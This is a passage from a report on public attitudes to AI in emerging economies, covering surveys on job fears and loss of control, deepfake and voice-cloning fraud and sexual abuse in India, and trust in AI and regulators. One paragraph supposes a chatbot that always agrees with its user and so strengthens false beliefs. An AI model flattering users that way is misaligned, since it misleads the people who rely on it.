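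More pressing problems probably also play a part. Afrobarometer, a network that polls across Africa, asked people in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025 which problems their governments should tackle first. Health was among the top three priorities for 38% and unemployment for 33%, according to Lekalake, Ntodwa and Azaglo (2026), in *Africa*. Young adults and city dwellers, the groups most likely to use AI, gave unemployment a higher priority than older and rural people did. Someone who cannot find work may see AI mainly as a way to earn or fear that it will make jobs harder to find, but Afrobarometer's data on priorities don't show which.

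Part of the general drop could also come from people in some regions giving shorter answers, or from Claude missing more in the languages it handles less well. Either would make every concern look rarer there, but would not explain why abstract worries fell more than practical ones.

### Job fears outside the circle of users

Pew's surveys are a check on the interviews, because Pew also reaches people who have never used a chatbot. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 and asked what AI would do to jobs over the next two decades. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency APN, lists many of the country results. In South Korea and Australia, 76% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, as did 71%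 in the United States. Nigeria was the only country where the optimists were ahead, by 27% to 26%. The other 47% of Nigerians gave neither answer, so the country looks more undecided than hopeful.

A looser question produced nearly the opposite result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation, includes a 2025 question on whether AI was more likely to create new jobs or to eliminate existing ones. More than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, India, Mexico, Japan and South Korea expected it to create more. The contrast is sharpest in South Korea, where internet use is close to universal, so a sample of internet users should not differ much from the public. The results may differ partly because Pew asked people to think two decades ahead, and because worry may have grown in the months between the surveys. Whether people in emerging economies seem to expect AI to bring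 them work depends heavily on which of the two questions they are asked.

Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, linked job fears to how much people have heard about AI, The News International reports. People in richer countries have heard more, and those who have heard more are more likely to think AI will eliminate jobs. If the link is causal, job fears in India or Kenya should grow as news of AI spreads. In India, Indonesia and Malaysia, people aged 18 to 34 worry more than older people that AI will take jobs. This fits Fagan's explanation, since young adults in most countries know more about AI.

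China seems to differ from the other Asian countries in Pew's findings. S&P Global (2026) asked Chinese respondents whether AI could someday eliminate their own job, and 55% of those aged 55 and over agreed strongly or somewhat, compared with 35% of older Americans. Only 9% of Chinese aged 18 to 24 agreed strongly, although more than a third of every age group agreed somewhat. This doesn't contradict Pew's findings, because a young person can expect AI to cut jobs in general and still think their own job is safe.

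Southeast Asia has a reputation as the world's most optimistic region about AI. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore told Ipsos that AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years, and more were excited than nervous, according to Stanford HAI. The Philippines is an exception. The International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and surgery by robots, and *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that Filipinos were the most concerned about all three. Across all the countries, about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs people do now.

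The same three researchers found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers. The rest was between people in the same country. Two neighbours in Manila may therefore disagree about driverless cars more than the average Filipino and the average Japanese do. Regional averages like those in the table above hide most of the disagreement within countries.

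Brazil again looks gloomier in Pew's results than among Claude users. In 2026, Pew found 52% of Brazilians more concerned than excited about AI, up slightly from 48% a year earlier, while Latin American Claude users had the second most positive mood of any region. Nigeria looks positive in both sources, so Nigerians' optimism seems fairly secure. Pew found slightly more concern than excitement there in 2025, but by 2026 the excited, at 25%, outnumbered the concerned.

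### When people speak of AI taking control

In June 2026 the research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including seven emerging economies (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Just over a third of all respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The most common fears about AI included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced systems.

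Worry about AI coexisted with optimism in much of the sample. Nigerians were the most likely to think that AI would, on balance, be good for society, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, and Indonesians, Mexicans and South Africans fell in between. Dahlkamp (2026) notes in *People around the world see a winner on AI* that the belief that AI will help society has also persisted in India and Singapore.

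The poll conflicts with Anthropic's interviews, in which only 6.7% raised existential risk, less than it first appears to. The third of poll respondents who were worried were rating AI in general against other world problems, and could have been worried about jobs. GZERO Media reports that "many" feared AI taking control but gives no percentage, and "many" could also describe the roughly 5,400 people who make up Anthropic's 6.7%.

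How common a fear appears also depends on how answers are classified. Anthropic's heading for existential risk covers AI that is uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned with humanity. Anthropic puts AI that makes decisions without oversight under autonomy and agency, which came up in 21.9% of interviews. An interview could count under both headings, so the share that raised at least one lies between 21.9% and 28.6%. If a pollster grouped all these answers as "loss of control", that fear would be among the most common in the interviews too.

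But the broader category mixes different worries. A Japanese student told the interviewer that Claude seemed to be drawing the line between them and that the student's opinions no longer felt like their own, which is a fear about personal dependence. A software engineer in South Korea said that "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself", which is much closer to what specialists mean by loss of control. Someone who writes that AI "takes control" could mean either of these, or that a bank or hospital lets software make decisions and leaves nobody to appeal to.

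The two projects also asked different questions. Anthropic's interviewer asked people to describe a personal wish and then asked what might work against it, so they thought about their own work and studies. Public First asked about the world's problems over five years. The personal question favours harms that people have already experienced, and hardly any chatbot user has experienced an AI system that its operators cannot stop. Anthropic noticed that people spoke from experience about personal effects and speculated about large-scale ones.

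Prompting can make an even larger difference. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, reports that 64% of people said they were concerned that AI was manipulating elections. In Anthropic's open interviews, only 3% raised harm to democracy, though some of the 13.6% who raised misinformation probably had elections in mind. Prompting has a similar effect on the hopes people name. When Anthropic showed a representative sample of 51,993 Americans a list of 17 hopes for AI and let them choose three, 48% chose curing disease. In the open interviews, only 9.4% of people mainly wanted AI to solve any large social problem, including disease. Some of this gap, but probably not all of it, arises because the classifier assigned each interviewee only one hope.

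Lists alone cannot explain why loss of control was so prominent in the Public First poll. Its respondents "described" scenarios, which suggests that at least some used their own words. In other polls with fixed questions, people do not put the gravest dangers first. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) lists misinformation, job displacement and data privacy as the top concerns, with fewer people worried about risks to human civilisation. Americans in the Public First poll also put misinformation, deepfakes and job loss at the top, according to Dahlkamp. A prompt may raise the number of people who say they fear loss of control without moving it above more familiar harms.

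Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The share of Americans in Public First's polls who thought AI would make society better fell from 40% to 31% over the year to 2026, so respondents in some countries were gloomier in mid-2026 than they would have been earlier.

It is unclear how much of this applies to poorer countries. Eight of the 15 countries in the Public First poll are rich, and the published list of common fears combines all 15, so it doesn't show whether Nigerians or Indonesians described AI taking control as often as Germans did. Anthropic's interviews give a partial answer: existential risk came up less in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia, while autonomy was among the top three concerns in virtually every region. Many Claude users in these regions therefore worry about who makes the decisions, and few mention a system escaping its makers. A right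 to have a person review automated decisions would address the worry about who decides, while testing frontier models before release is mostly a response to the risk of escape.

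## Impersonation and deepfakes in India

Anthropic's interviews had no category for impersonation, the use of AI to pass as a real person by copying their voice, face or writing style. In India, police, pollsters, journalists and women's groups have gathered evidence about it. They know a good deal about what victims experience and want, but much less about how many frauds involve AI.

### How the deception works

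Fraudsters can use software to produce new speech in someone's voice from a recording of it, and a short clip from a video posted online may be enough. Seth's *When your voice is no longer proof* (2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who took a call from someone who sounded exactly like Ajoy, an acquaintance. The caller said that a relative was in hospital and urgently needed money, and the man sent 95,990 rupees (about $1,000) within the hour. When he rang the real Ajoy, he learned that Ajoy had never called.

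Scammers also copy the voices of respected community figures and officials. In Mumbai, police say a 69-year-old man lost 5 million rupees to a caller who sounded like a respected figure in his community (Yuvrraj, 2026, *The call will sound like your son*). In Nagpur, fraudsters used the cloned voice and photograph of the city's police commissioner.

Fraudsters also impersonate famous people. A 38-year-old woman in Pune lost 409,000 rupees after a fake Instagram video showed the industrialist Ratan Tata promising high returns from share trading, according to Webindia123's *Pune* (2026). Other fake videos show the prime minister and state chief ministers announcing welfare schemes that don't exist, and viewers who hope to benefit then lose money through UPI, India's instant payment system, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026).

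Impersonation threatens both banks and their customers. Punjab National Bank warned its customers in October 2026 about callers who imitate relatives and invent an emergency, according to IANS's *PNB warns customers against AI voice cloning, deepfake frauds* (2026). Fraudsters can also use a faked face to pass a bank's identity checks. In June the Home Ministry urged banks and financial technology firms to strengthen those checks, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026).

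Sexual blackmail used to require a real intimate picture, but blackmailers can now fake one from an ordinary photograph. They can also use deepfakes to obtain real recordings. In *AI Can Make Mistakes*, Chatterjee describes a software engineer in Bengaluru who matched with a woman on a dating app in January 2026. She was a deepfake, and the blackmailers recorded him undressing on a video call. He paid them 150,000 rupees.

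### A case in Assam

In July 2025 police in Assam, a state in the north-east, arrested a 30-year-old mechanical engineer and accused him of using his former girlfriend's face to create a fictional celebrity. The Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by the news outlet Decode and Tattle, follows the case from the couple's break-up to June 2026, when the trial had not yet begun.

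Police say he started around 2018 with a face-swapping app and about a dozen pictures, and learned the technique from YouTube. As better tools came on sale, he moved on to generating images and then video. He gave the character a backstory in which she had bought her way out of sex work, and her Instagram account gained 1.4 million followers. Subscribers could pay for explicit material. Police estimate that he made 1 million rupees in the seven months before his arrest.

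The woman herself, a homemaker in a small town, knew nothing about this until the national press profiled the character as a real person. Her family went to the police, who raided the engineer's home nine days later. Meta, which owns Instagram, had helped the police trace him through a phone number and connection data.

The case stalled after the arrest. The police missed the 60-day deadline for filing charges, so he got bail in September. Ten months after the arrest they were still waiting for the forensic report on his devices. His father believes that someone framed him. The woman, who once had political ambitions, has withdrawn from public life. Many of the channels that spread her images are still running, with other women's photographs.

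### How much of the fraud involves AI

Indians reported losing 225 billion rupees (roughly $2.5 billion) to cyber fraud in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, according to Home Ministry data in ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025*. Reported cases rose from 2.27 million to 2.82 million.

| Type of crime | Share of money lost (%) | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 76 | 35 |
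| Digital arrest | 9 | 6 |
| Sextortion | 4 | 19 |
| All others | 11 | 40 |

In a "digital arrest", callers pose as police or other officials and hold the victim on a video call until he or she pays. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images.

The ministry's categories don't separate crimes that used AI from those that didn't, and Seth notes that the government has no national figure for voice-cloning fraud. An investment fraud may start with a deepfake, as the one in Pune did, or with a text message promoting a share. A digital arrest always involves impersonation, but a uniform and a stern manner can be enough without AI. The official data therefore don't show how much of the 225 billion rupees depended on AI.

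Records of sexual deepfakes are no better. Decode used freedom-of-information requests to ask the government's cybercrime centre, its crime statistics bureau and the IT ministry how many complaints they had received about AI-made intimate images. All three replied that they had no information. The cybercrime centre said complaints go automatically to the state police. The statistics bureau also counts a case with several offences only under the one that carries the heaviest punishment, so it doesn't count a deepfake that forms part of a more serious crime. It recorded 55 cases of online pornography and obscene content against women in 2024 in Maharashtra, a state of more than 120 million people.

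Surveys of victims might fill the gap, but they disagree. In a 2025 online survey of about 500 Indian adults for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, 10% believed that an AI-enabled scam had targeted them (Falvey and Hackwood, 2025, *India Consumer Scam Report 2025*). In a survey by the security company McAfee, one in five said they had experienced a voice-cloning scam (Voice&Data, *McAfee report highlights growing digital scams in India*). McAfee's figure is twice the GSMA's, although it covers only one kind of AI scam. McAfee sells protection against scams, and its sample may differ too. Neither number is reliable, because a victim can mistake a good human mimic for a machine, and someone completely fooled by a clone may never find out.

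A third figure circulates more widely than either. In 2026 Chatterjee quoted a think tank's statement that 47% of Indian adults had been victims of an AI voice-cloning or deepfake scam or knew a victim, against 25% worldwide, and that 83% of the victims lost money. The think tank attributed this to a 2025 analysis, but The Free Press Journal's *AI-fake voice scams hit almost 50% Indians surveyed by McAfee* reports the same three percentages from a 2023 McAfee survey with 1,010 Indian respondents. The figure is therefore at least two years older than the think tank stated. It also overstates the share of adults who were victims, because it includes people who only knew one, and a single victim with ten friends can add eleven people to the count.

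### What Indians say they fear

McAfee also produced the most familiar list of Indian fears about deepfakes, from a survey in January and February 2024. The survey is old and McAfee sells security software, but few others have asked so directly. When asked which uses of deepfakes worried them, 55% of Indian respondents named cyberbullying, 52% fake pornography, 49% scams, 44% the impersonation of public figures and 31% interference in elections, according to Firstpost's *Over 75% of Indians exposed to deepfake videos* (2024). Elections ranked low although India was weeks away from a general election. Cyberbullying and pornography ranked slightly above scams, but if about a seventh of the 7,000 people in the seven-country survey were Indian, the gap between pornography and scams is too small to rely on. The gap between either of those and elections is large enough to rely on.

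The GSMA survey is newer, and its sponsor has a different interest, since the report recommends fraud checks that mobile operators can provide. It found that 58% of respondents were very worried about scams and another 35% had some concern, while 42% thought the risk was increasing rapidly. More than half had fallen for a scam. These worries are about scams of every kind, of which the most common were goods that never arrived, false job offers, payment links and stolen accounts. Only 17% of victims reported someone posing as an official. Fear of fraud in India is therefore much broader than fear of AI. When a politician or a news report calls a scam a deepfake, some of that fear may become fear of AI.

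Childlight, an institute that studies child sexual abuse, commissioned a January 2026 poll of 410 young internet users after reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was producing sexualised images of children. Most respondents called AI both good and harmful, and 94% called AI-made sexual images of children harmful. Almost 89% wanted internet and social media companies to have a duty to use technology such as AI to find and remove harmful content before it spreads. One 21-year-old man also asked for clear rules, better education for children and AI "designed with strong safety".

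In the Childlight poll, 19% of young women were not confident that AI was developing in ways that protect young people, compared with 11% of young men. With about 205 people in each group, this eight-point gap is only just larger than chance would produce in a random sample, but it fits with the fact that sexual deepfakes mostly target women.

### Women who stop posting photographs

The best evidence on those targets comes from Meri Trustline, a helpline for survivors of online abuse run by the Rati Foundation in Mumbai. In *Make it Real*, a report based on the helpline's cases, Rati and Tattle found that 92% of the cases involving AI targeted women, compared with 72% of all cases involving digitally altered images. NWMI, a network of Indian women journalists, has misquoted the 92% as the share of victims who are ordinary women rather than celebrities, though most callers probably are ordinary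 women.

In most of the AI cases, the abuser and the target had no previous connection, unlike in the Assam case, where the abuser was a vengeful former boyfriend. Siddharth, a co-founder of Rati, told Decode that a boyfriend once needed to have a woman's nude pictures before he could threaten her with them, but now anybody can threaten to make one. He estimated that at least 10% of the helpline's cases involve images made or edited with AI. These cases come only from people who know the helpline exists and dare to call, so the true pattern could be different.

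One caller, a 31-year-old woman from Assam, downloaded a loan app in April 2025 and uploaded the photograph and tax card it required. Within days, blackmailers were threatening her with AI-generated nude images made from the photograph. When she refused to pay, they sent one of the images to her contacts. She told the counsellors that people may have suspected it was fake, but she still felt as though she had been "involved in something dirty".

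*Unpacking the Frame* (2025), a research poster on image-based abuse in India, helps explain her reaction. Most studies of such abuse come from richer countries and treat it as an invasion of privacy. In India, where families may tie their honour to women's bodies, even a picture that isn't nude can do serious damage. Proving that the picture is fake doesn't undo the damage, because the shame comes from relatives and neighbours having seen it.

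Many women respond by making themselves less visible. According to StopVAW's *India*, which summarises press coverage of the Rati and Tattle study, some retreat from social media, avoid cameras or replace their profile picture with a drawing. Crime statistics don't capture this withdrawal. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an interview study from neighbouring Bangladesh, describes a 23-year-old student whose fellow students circulated explicit images with her face. She was pressured into resigning from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. She didn't go to the police because she thought they couldn't find the culprits and would attract the press.

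Older people are more visible in the fraud figures than in interviews. A minister told parliament that 103,488 senior citizens reported financial cyber fraud in 2025 and lost 40 billion rupees, according to Yuvrraj. That is about 4% of the complaints and 18% of the money lost. The average loss was about 387,000 rupees for a senior citizen and, if the two sets of figures cover the same complaints, about 80,000 for everyone else. Outlook Money's *Cybercrime surges 212 per cent in five years since 2019* reports that the crime statistics bureau keeps no separate count of senior citizens' complaints, so these figures call for caution. Older people probably lose more partly because they have more savings, and the data don't show how many of them heard a cloned voice.

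Rural phone users are even harder to study. The GSMA and Childlight polls reached only people who are online, so they missed villagers who get voice calls on basic handsets. Many rural women told Video Volunteers that their family shares one phone, so a blackmailer's message may reach a woman's relatives before it reaches her.

### A victim, a culprit and a loss

Impersonation is easy to picture. Most people can imagine their own mother answering a scammer's call and guess what she would do. The crime is an old one done with a new tool, so people can understand it without knowing how a model works. Victims lose money or have their reputations ruined, and they can already complain to a bank, the police or a helpline. Loss of control is harder to imagine because it would harm everyone and might not be any particular person's fault.

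Real cases are more complicated than that. An officer in Assam's cybercrime unit told Decode that investigators may reach the first layer of a fraud but very rarely the person behind it. The woman with the loan app never learned who had blackmailed her. In the GSMA survey, 35% of scam victims lost no money but still described some harm. Even an arrest can mislead people about the cause. The press presented the engineer in Assam as the mastermind, but the services he had paid for kept operating, and anyone else could still pay for them.

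### Refunds, arrests and takedowns

India runs a telephone helpline, 1930, and a system that tries to freeze a stolen payment before the fraudster withdraws it. The system started in 2021 and by June 2026 had saved 112 billion rupees across 3.28 million complaints, according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud*. That is about half of what Indians lost in 2025 alone. The central bank has had rules since 2017 on how much of a fraudulent payment the customer must bear, and in April 2026 it published a discussion paper on further safeguards, according to a parliamentary reply on TaxGuru, a legal information site. The 2017 rules covered payments the customer had not authorised, whereas the man in Kolkata made his transfer himself.

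Victims also want the police to act. Equality Now's *10 things we found about technology-facilitated gender-based violence in India* (2025) summarises interviews that the women's rights organisation and Breakthrough, an Indian group, held with survivors in cities including Delhi, Hyderabad, Kochi and Patna. Many survivors defined justice as fast punishment, and they also wanted support and dignity while they recovered. Instead, they often met officers who blamed them, or who delayed or refused to open a case. In 2025, police formally opened 55,484 cybercrime cases of all kinds, about 2% of the number reported. ThePrint's sources in the Home Ministry say that banks and police often block the money before a complaint becomes a formal case. That may be true of fraud, but blocking money doesn't help a woman whose picture is already circulating.

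Campaigners disagree about whether the law is at fault. Equality Now says that existing laws don't cover deepfakes. Rati and Tattle say the laws are adequate but victims can't get anyone to apply them. The Assam case supports the second view. The police had plenty of offences to choose from, including forgery, defamation, sexual harassment and identity theft, but the forensic report delayed them. Persis Sidhva, an advocate in Mumbai, told Decode that a new law would not change that.

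Survey support is strongest for requiring platforms to take fake videos down. After a deepfake of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread widely in late 2023, the polling platform LocalCircles asked Indians what should happen in such cases. Inc42's *Most Indians Want 24-Hour Deadline For Social Media Platforms To Remove Deepfakes* reports that 56% wanted platforms to have to remove a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint. The poll reached 32,000 people in 319 districts, but 64% of them were men, according to Entrepreneur India, so it underrepresented women, whom sexual deepfakes mostly target. Government rules from February 2026 go further than this majority asked, giving platforms two hours to remove intimate images posted without consent and requiring labels on AI-generated content.

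In Karnataka, a network of anonymous accounts hid AI-made nude images of a 16-year-old girl inside her own videos, and Instagram at first told the helpline that the content did not break its standards. Rati and Tattle found that a copyright complaint often got an image removed faster than a report of abuse did. The survivors in these studies cared much more about removal than about labels, although most of the affluent Indians in Ipsos's survey wanted companies to disclose their use of AI. Labelling a fake nude does not remove it, and fraudsters have no reason to label cloned voices.

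### Whom people hold responsible

Scam victims complain to several kinds of institution. In the GSMA survey, among victims who had either reported a scam or decided not to, 46% went to the platform, 40% to a bank or payment app, 37% to the police and 33% to their phone or internet company, while 14% told nobody. Asked who should take the lead in protecting them, respondents named the government, banks, police and telecom companies, and they named telecom companies more often than people in other countries did. They rated all the institutions poorly on protection, and rated banks and device makers especially poorly compared with people elsewhere in Asia.

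The GSMA survey's list of protectors had banks, telecom companies, device and platform providers, online marketplaces and the government, but not the companies that build AI models. The Childlight question about removing harmful content named internet and social media companies. These surveys therefore can't show whether Indians blame the model's maker. When survivors in the interviews talk about technology companies, they usually mean platforms that are slow to remove an image. Amanda Manyame of Equality Now asked for companies to take responsibility "for harms happening on their platforms", according to eShe's *Girija Oak's AI-morphed photos yet another example of how India's online spaces* (2025).

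Decode and Tattle found that all the video models they analysed in the trade in fake sexual images were adapted from one family of models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to download and modify. American companies hosted the adapted versions, and payment firms and app stores took a share of the money. Michelle Ding, a researcher at Brown University, told Decode and Tattle that closing single apps is futile because new ones soon replace them, and that payment companies are a better target. Targeting them would put pressure on the people who profit from the trade but would require nothing of the company that trained the original models. The lawyer for the accused engineer admitted to Decode that he found it hard to understand how the images are made or who exactly profits from the tools.

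Grok is the exception, because the same company runs the chatbot and the social network where its images appear. When users generated undressed images of women who had posted ordinary photographs on X, regulators in several countries demanded explanations, and complaints about the platform also concerned the chatbot's developer.

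## Trust in AI and in government

Trust in AI affects whether people notice a harm, whom they blame for it and whether they ask anyone to prevent it. A woman who finds her face in a fake nude knows that somebody has wronged her, but a man who takes the wrong medicine because an app recommended it may think the mistake was his own. Trust in government has a less predictable effect, because it can lead people to support new rules or to assume that the government is already dealing with the problem.

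### AI authority in India before ChatGPT

Researchers interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459 for a study published in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. They wanted to study a place where people aspired to AI, because most earlier research came from places where people were sceptical of it. Of those surveyed, 79.2% were willing to accept an AI system's decisions.

The researchers called the pattern "AI authority". People treated AI as entitled to influence what they did, without much evidence of what it could do. Four attitudes went with this. The first was faith that the system was correct. The researchers quote the view that AI is "100% right and safe", and a patient who believes that has no reason to check a diagnosis with a doctor. The second was forgiveness of mistakes. A farmer might excuse an app that misidentified a pest because he thinks it is still learning. The third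 was self-blame for the system's errors. A woman whom a lending app wrongly rejects may conclude that she filled in the form badly. The fourth was gratitude for what AI offers. A borrower refused by the banks may be so glad of an app's loan that he never questions its fees.

Each of these attitudes makes people less likely to complain, and regulators who receive no complaints may conclude that nothing is wrong. The researchers warned that such tolerance could cause irreversible harm and asked developers to reconsider how they measure success. A company that counts how often users accept its system's decisions would record misplaced faith as a good result.

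AI's authority in India probably came partly from the flaws of the systems it seemed likely to replace. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes a mood of "AI euphoria". Many interviewees said that Indians saw public AI projects as a modern way to fix old inefficiencies in distributing resources. AI also had a reputation for being neutral and free of human involvement, which must appeal to people who have had to depend on officials' favours. But outside researchers and civil-society groups struggled to get the data and documentation they needed to check public AI systems.

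Even good information might not have helped everyone. In *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied financially stressed Indians who used instant-loan platforms. They note that audits and explanations, two common ways of holding an algorithm's owner to account, may work less well outside the Global North. A borrower who needs money today can understand how a lender's software works and still have nowhere else to borrow.

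### Signs of doubt since then

The 459 respondents of the 2022 study were probably better informed than most Indians, since more than a third of Indian adults told Pew in 2025 that they had heard nothing about AI. The respondents also formed their views of AI before chatbots, whose mistakes users can often see for themselves. Later surveys asked different questions, so they give only a rough idea of whether the four attitudes have lasted.

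Some Indians still say they would blame themselves for an AI tool's mistake. In *The AI trust index* (2026), a survey of 1,000 working Indians by the Indian software company Zoho, one in four said they would do so if the tool gave them wrong medical advice. The question was hypothetical, and without figures from other countries we cannot tell whether Indians blame themselves unusually often.

Faith in AI looks weaker. According to Stanford HAI, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country in Ipsos's survey, while the share who were excited rose by only 2. Changes in how Ipsos finds its Indian respondents could explain some of the rise in nervousness. Anthropic's interviews also suggest weaker faith, since unreliability was among the most common concerns in virtually every region. People who complain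 of false answers don't think AI is always right, though they may forgive its mistakes and keep using it.

An online experiment casts doubt on the idea that Indians defer to machines more than other people do. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 302 Indians and 351 people from the mostly rich OECD countries trained on a simulation and then carried out four missions in it. The OECD participants thought human experts less capable than AI but more morally trustworthy. The Indians trusted human experts more than AI, and held both equally responsible. However, the researchers recruited the Indians through Mechanical Turk and the others through Prolific, which may partly explain the difference. People can also accept an AI's decision while trusting a human more, especially where no human expert is available.

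Young Indians may rely on AI for reasons other than a belief in its authority. *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024), a study of 28 young people in Bangalore and 26 in New York, lists rules of thumb they used to decide what to trust online. One was that generative AI can settle doubts because it combines many people's perspectives. The study also found a preference for ordinary people over official sources when making big decisions. Someone who thinks this way treats a chatbot as a well-informed group of people, and may be more willing to disagree with it than with an authority.

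### The chatbot and the company behind it

People can trust a chatbot without trusting the company that makes it. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, held its Global Dialogues, seven rounds of online discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. If the same people answered both questions, at least about 21% trusted chatbots but not the companies.

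Participants also ranked chatbots above faith leaders, corporations and civil servants, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. About 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, though this could reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of chatbots. The published summary has no breakdown by country, and one would mean little because each round had about 12 people per country if participants were spread evenly.

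The Collective Intelligence Project argues that this gap weakens systems of accountability built around institutions. Trust in a chatbot also makes some harms harder to see. After talking to a chatbot, 44.5% of participants felt more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% felt less certain. A chatbot that always agrees with its user can strengthen a false belief without stating anything false, and a user who trusts it has little reason to report a problem. Even so, 55% of participants thought AI would make good jobs harder to find.

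Gillespie and colleagues report on a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In every country, respondents trusted the technical ability of AI systems more than their safety, security and effects on society. People who trust AI's technical ability can therefore still have doubts that a safety rule would address.

Some people in China judge AI tools partly by where they were made. *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, describes interviews with 20 residents of Shanghai, including office workers, students and small business owners. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese-made AI tools, a preference the article links to national identity. A sample of 20 people from one rich city can't represent China as a whole.

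In the United States, by contrast, half of adults use AI chatbots, but 67% distrust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust companies to manage it responsibly, according to a Pew survey reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

### Nine in ten Indians trust India to regulate AI

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various countries, and the European Union, to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% had some or a lot of trust in their own country, the highest share of any country surveyed. Poushter and colleagues report that 71% there had a lot of trust, compared with 39% in Israel, the next highest.

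The published questionnaire shows no filter on this question, so interviewers apparently asked everyone. In India, 89% of adults trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 46% had said they had heard of it. At least 43% therefore trusted India to regulate AI without having reported hearing of it.

Interviewers also asked about "India" rather than the government, a ministry or a regulator, so people may have been expressing patriotism or general confidence in the state. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust in their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. Pew found no such link in India, perhaps because nearly everyone there trusted the country, which left little room for a difference. It also found none in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or Turkey.

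The table shows the percentage of adults in each country who trusted each regulator.

| Country | Own country | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 64 | 44 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| South Africa | 64 | 50 | 42 | 57 |
| South Korea | 55 | 58 | 53 | 21 |
| Kenya | 54 | 62 | 58 | 61 |
| Mexico | 50 | 24 | 35 | 38 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 79 | 72 | 79 |
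| Brazil | 36 | 35 | 26 | 32 |

Nigerians trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI far more than they trusted Nigeria. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a Nigerian who wants frontier models tested might reasonably prefer a foreign regulator to do it. No regulator had the trust of a majority of Brazilians. Support for a rule could therefore depend heavily on who would enforce it.

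Ipsos asks a similar question about people's own governments. In Indonesia, 76% expressed trust in its online survey, close to the 74% in Pew's interviews. The gap was larger in the United States, where 31% trusted their government in Ipsos's survey and 44% trusted the United States in Pew's. Some Americans may trust their country but not its current government.

### Permission without pressure

In the 47-country survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more confident that industry would develop and use AI in the public interest, and more likely to think existing regulation and safeguards were adequate. These differences remained after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for age and education. The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United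 Arab Emirates.

Across all 47 countries, 70% said AI needed regulation and 43% said their country's existing laws were sufficient. Those shares add up to 113%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 13% held both views. People who held both views count towards the 70% but would have no reason to ask for a new law, because they believe the necessary rules already exist.

A trusting public may therefore allow a government to regulate frontier models without pressing it to do so. If India's government proposed outside testing, the Pew result suggests that few people would object to the state having that power, but many might assume no rules were needed if the government proposed none. Anthropic's interviews fit this reading, since people in poorer regions rarely complained of missing rules unprompted. Distrust can have the opposite effect. Americans had less trust in their government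 to regulate AI than people in any other country Ipsos surveyed, yet 41% of them thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker in Nigeria than in India. The Melbourne and KPMG survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the population. Pew, which interviewed Nigerians face-to-face, found that 37% distrusted their country to regulate AI, so Nigerians in general may be less satisfied than the online respondents. The two surveys agree more closely in India, though neither distinguishes confidence in particular safeguards from goodwill towards the state.

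### Chinese optimism

Polls in China show some of the most favourable views of AI anywhere. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Vivian Wang. In an Ipsos poll, more than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found that 80% of the students they polled at two elite universities thought AI would do more good than harm. Pew did not survey people in China, so these figures cannot be checked against face-to-face interviews with a random sample.

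The contrast also shows in behaviour. When the Chinese video generator Seedance produced a realistic fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise, Hollywood writers and filmmakers said their jobs would soon be obsolete. In China, many people were proud, shares in short-video companies rose, and the director Jia Zhangke made a short film with the tool.

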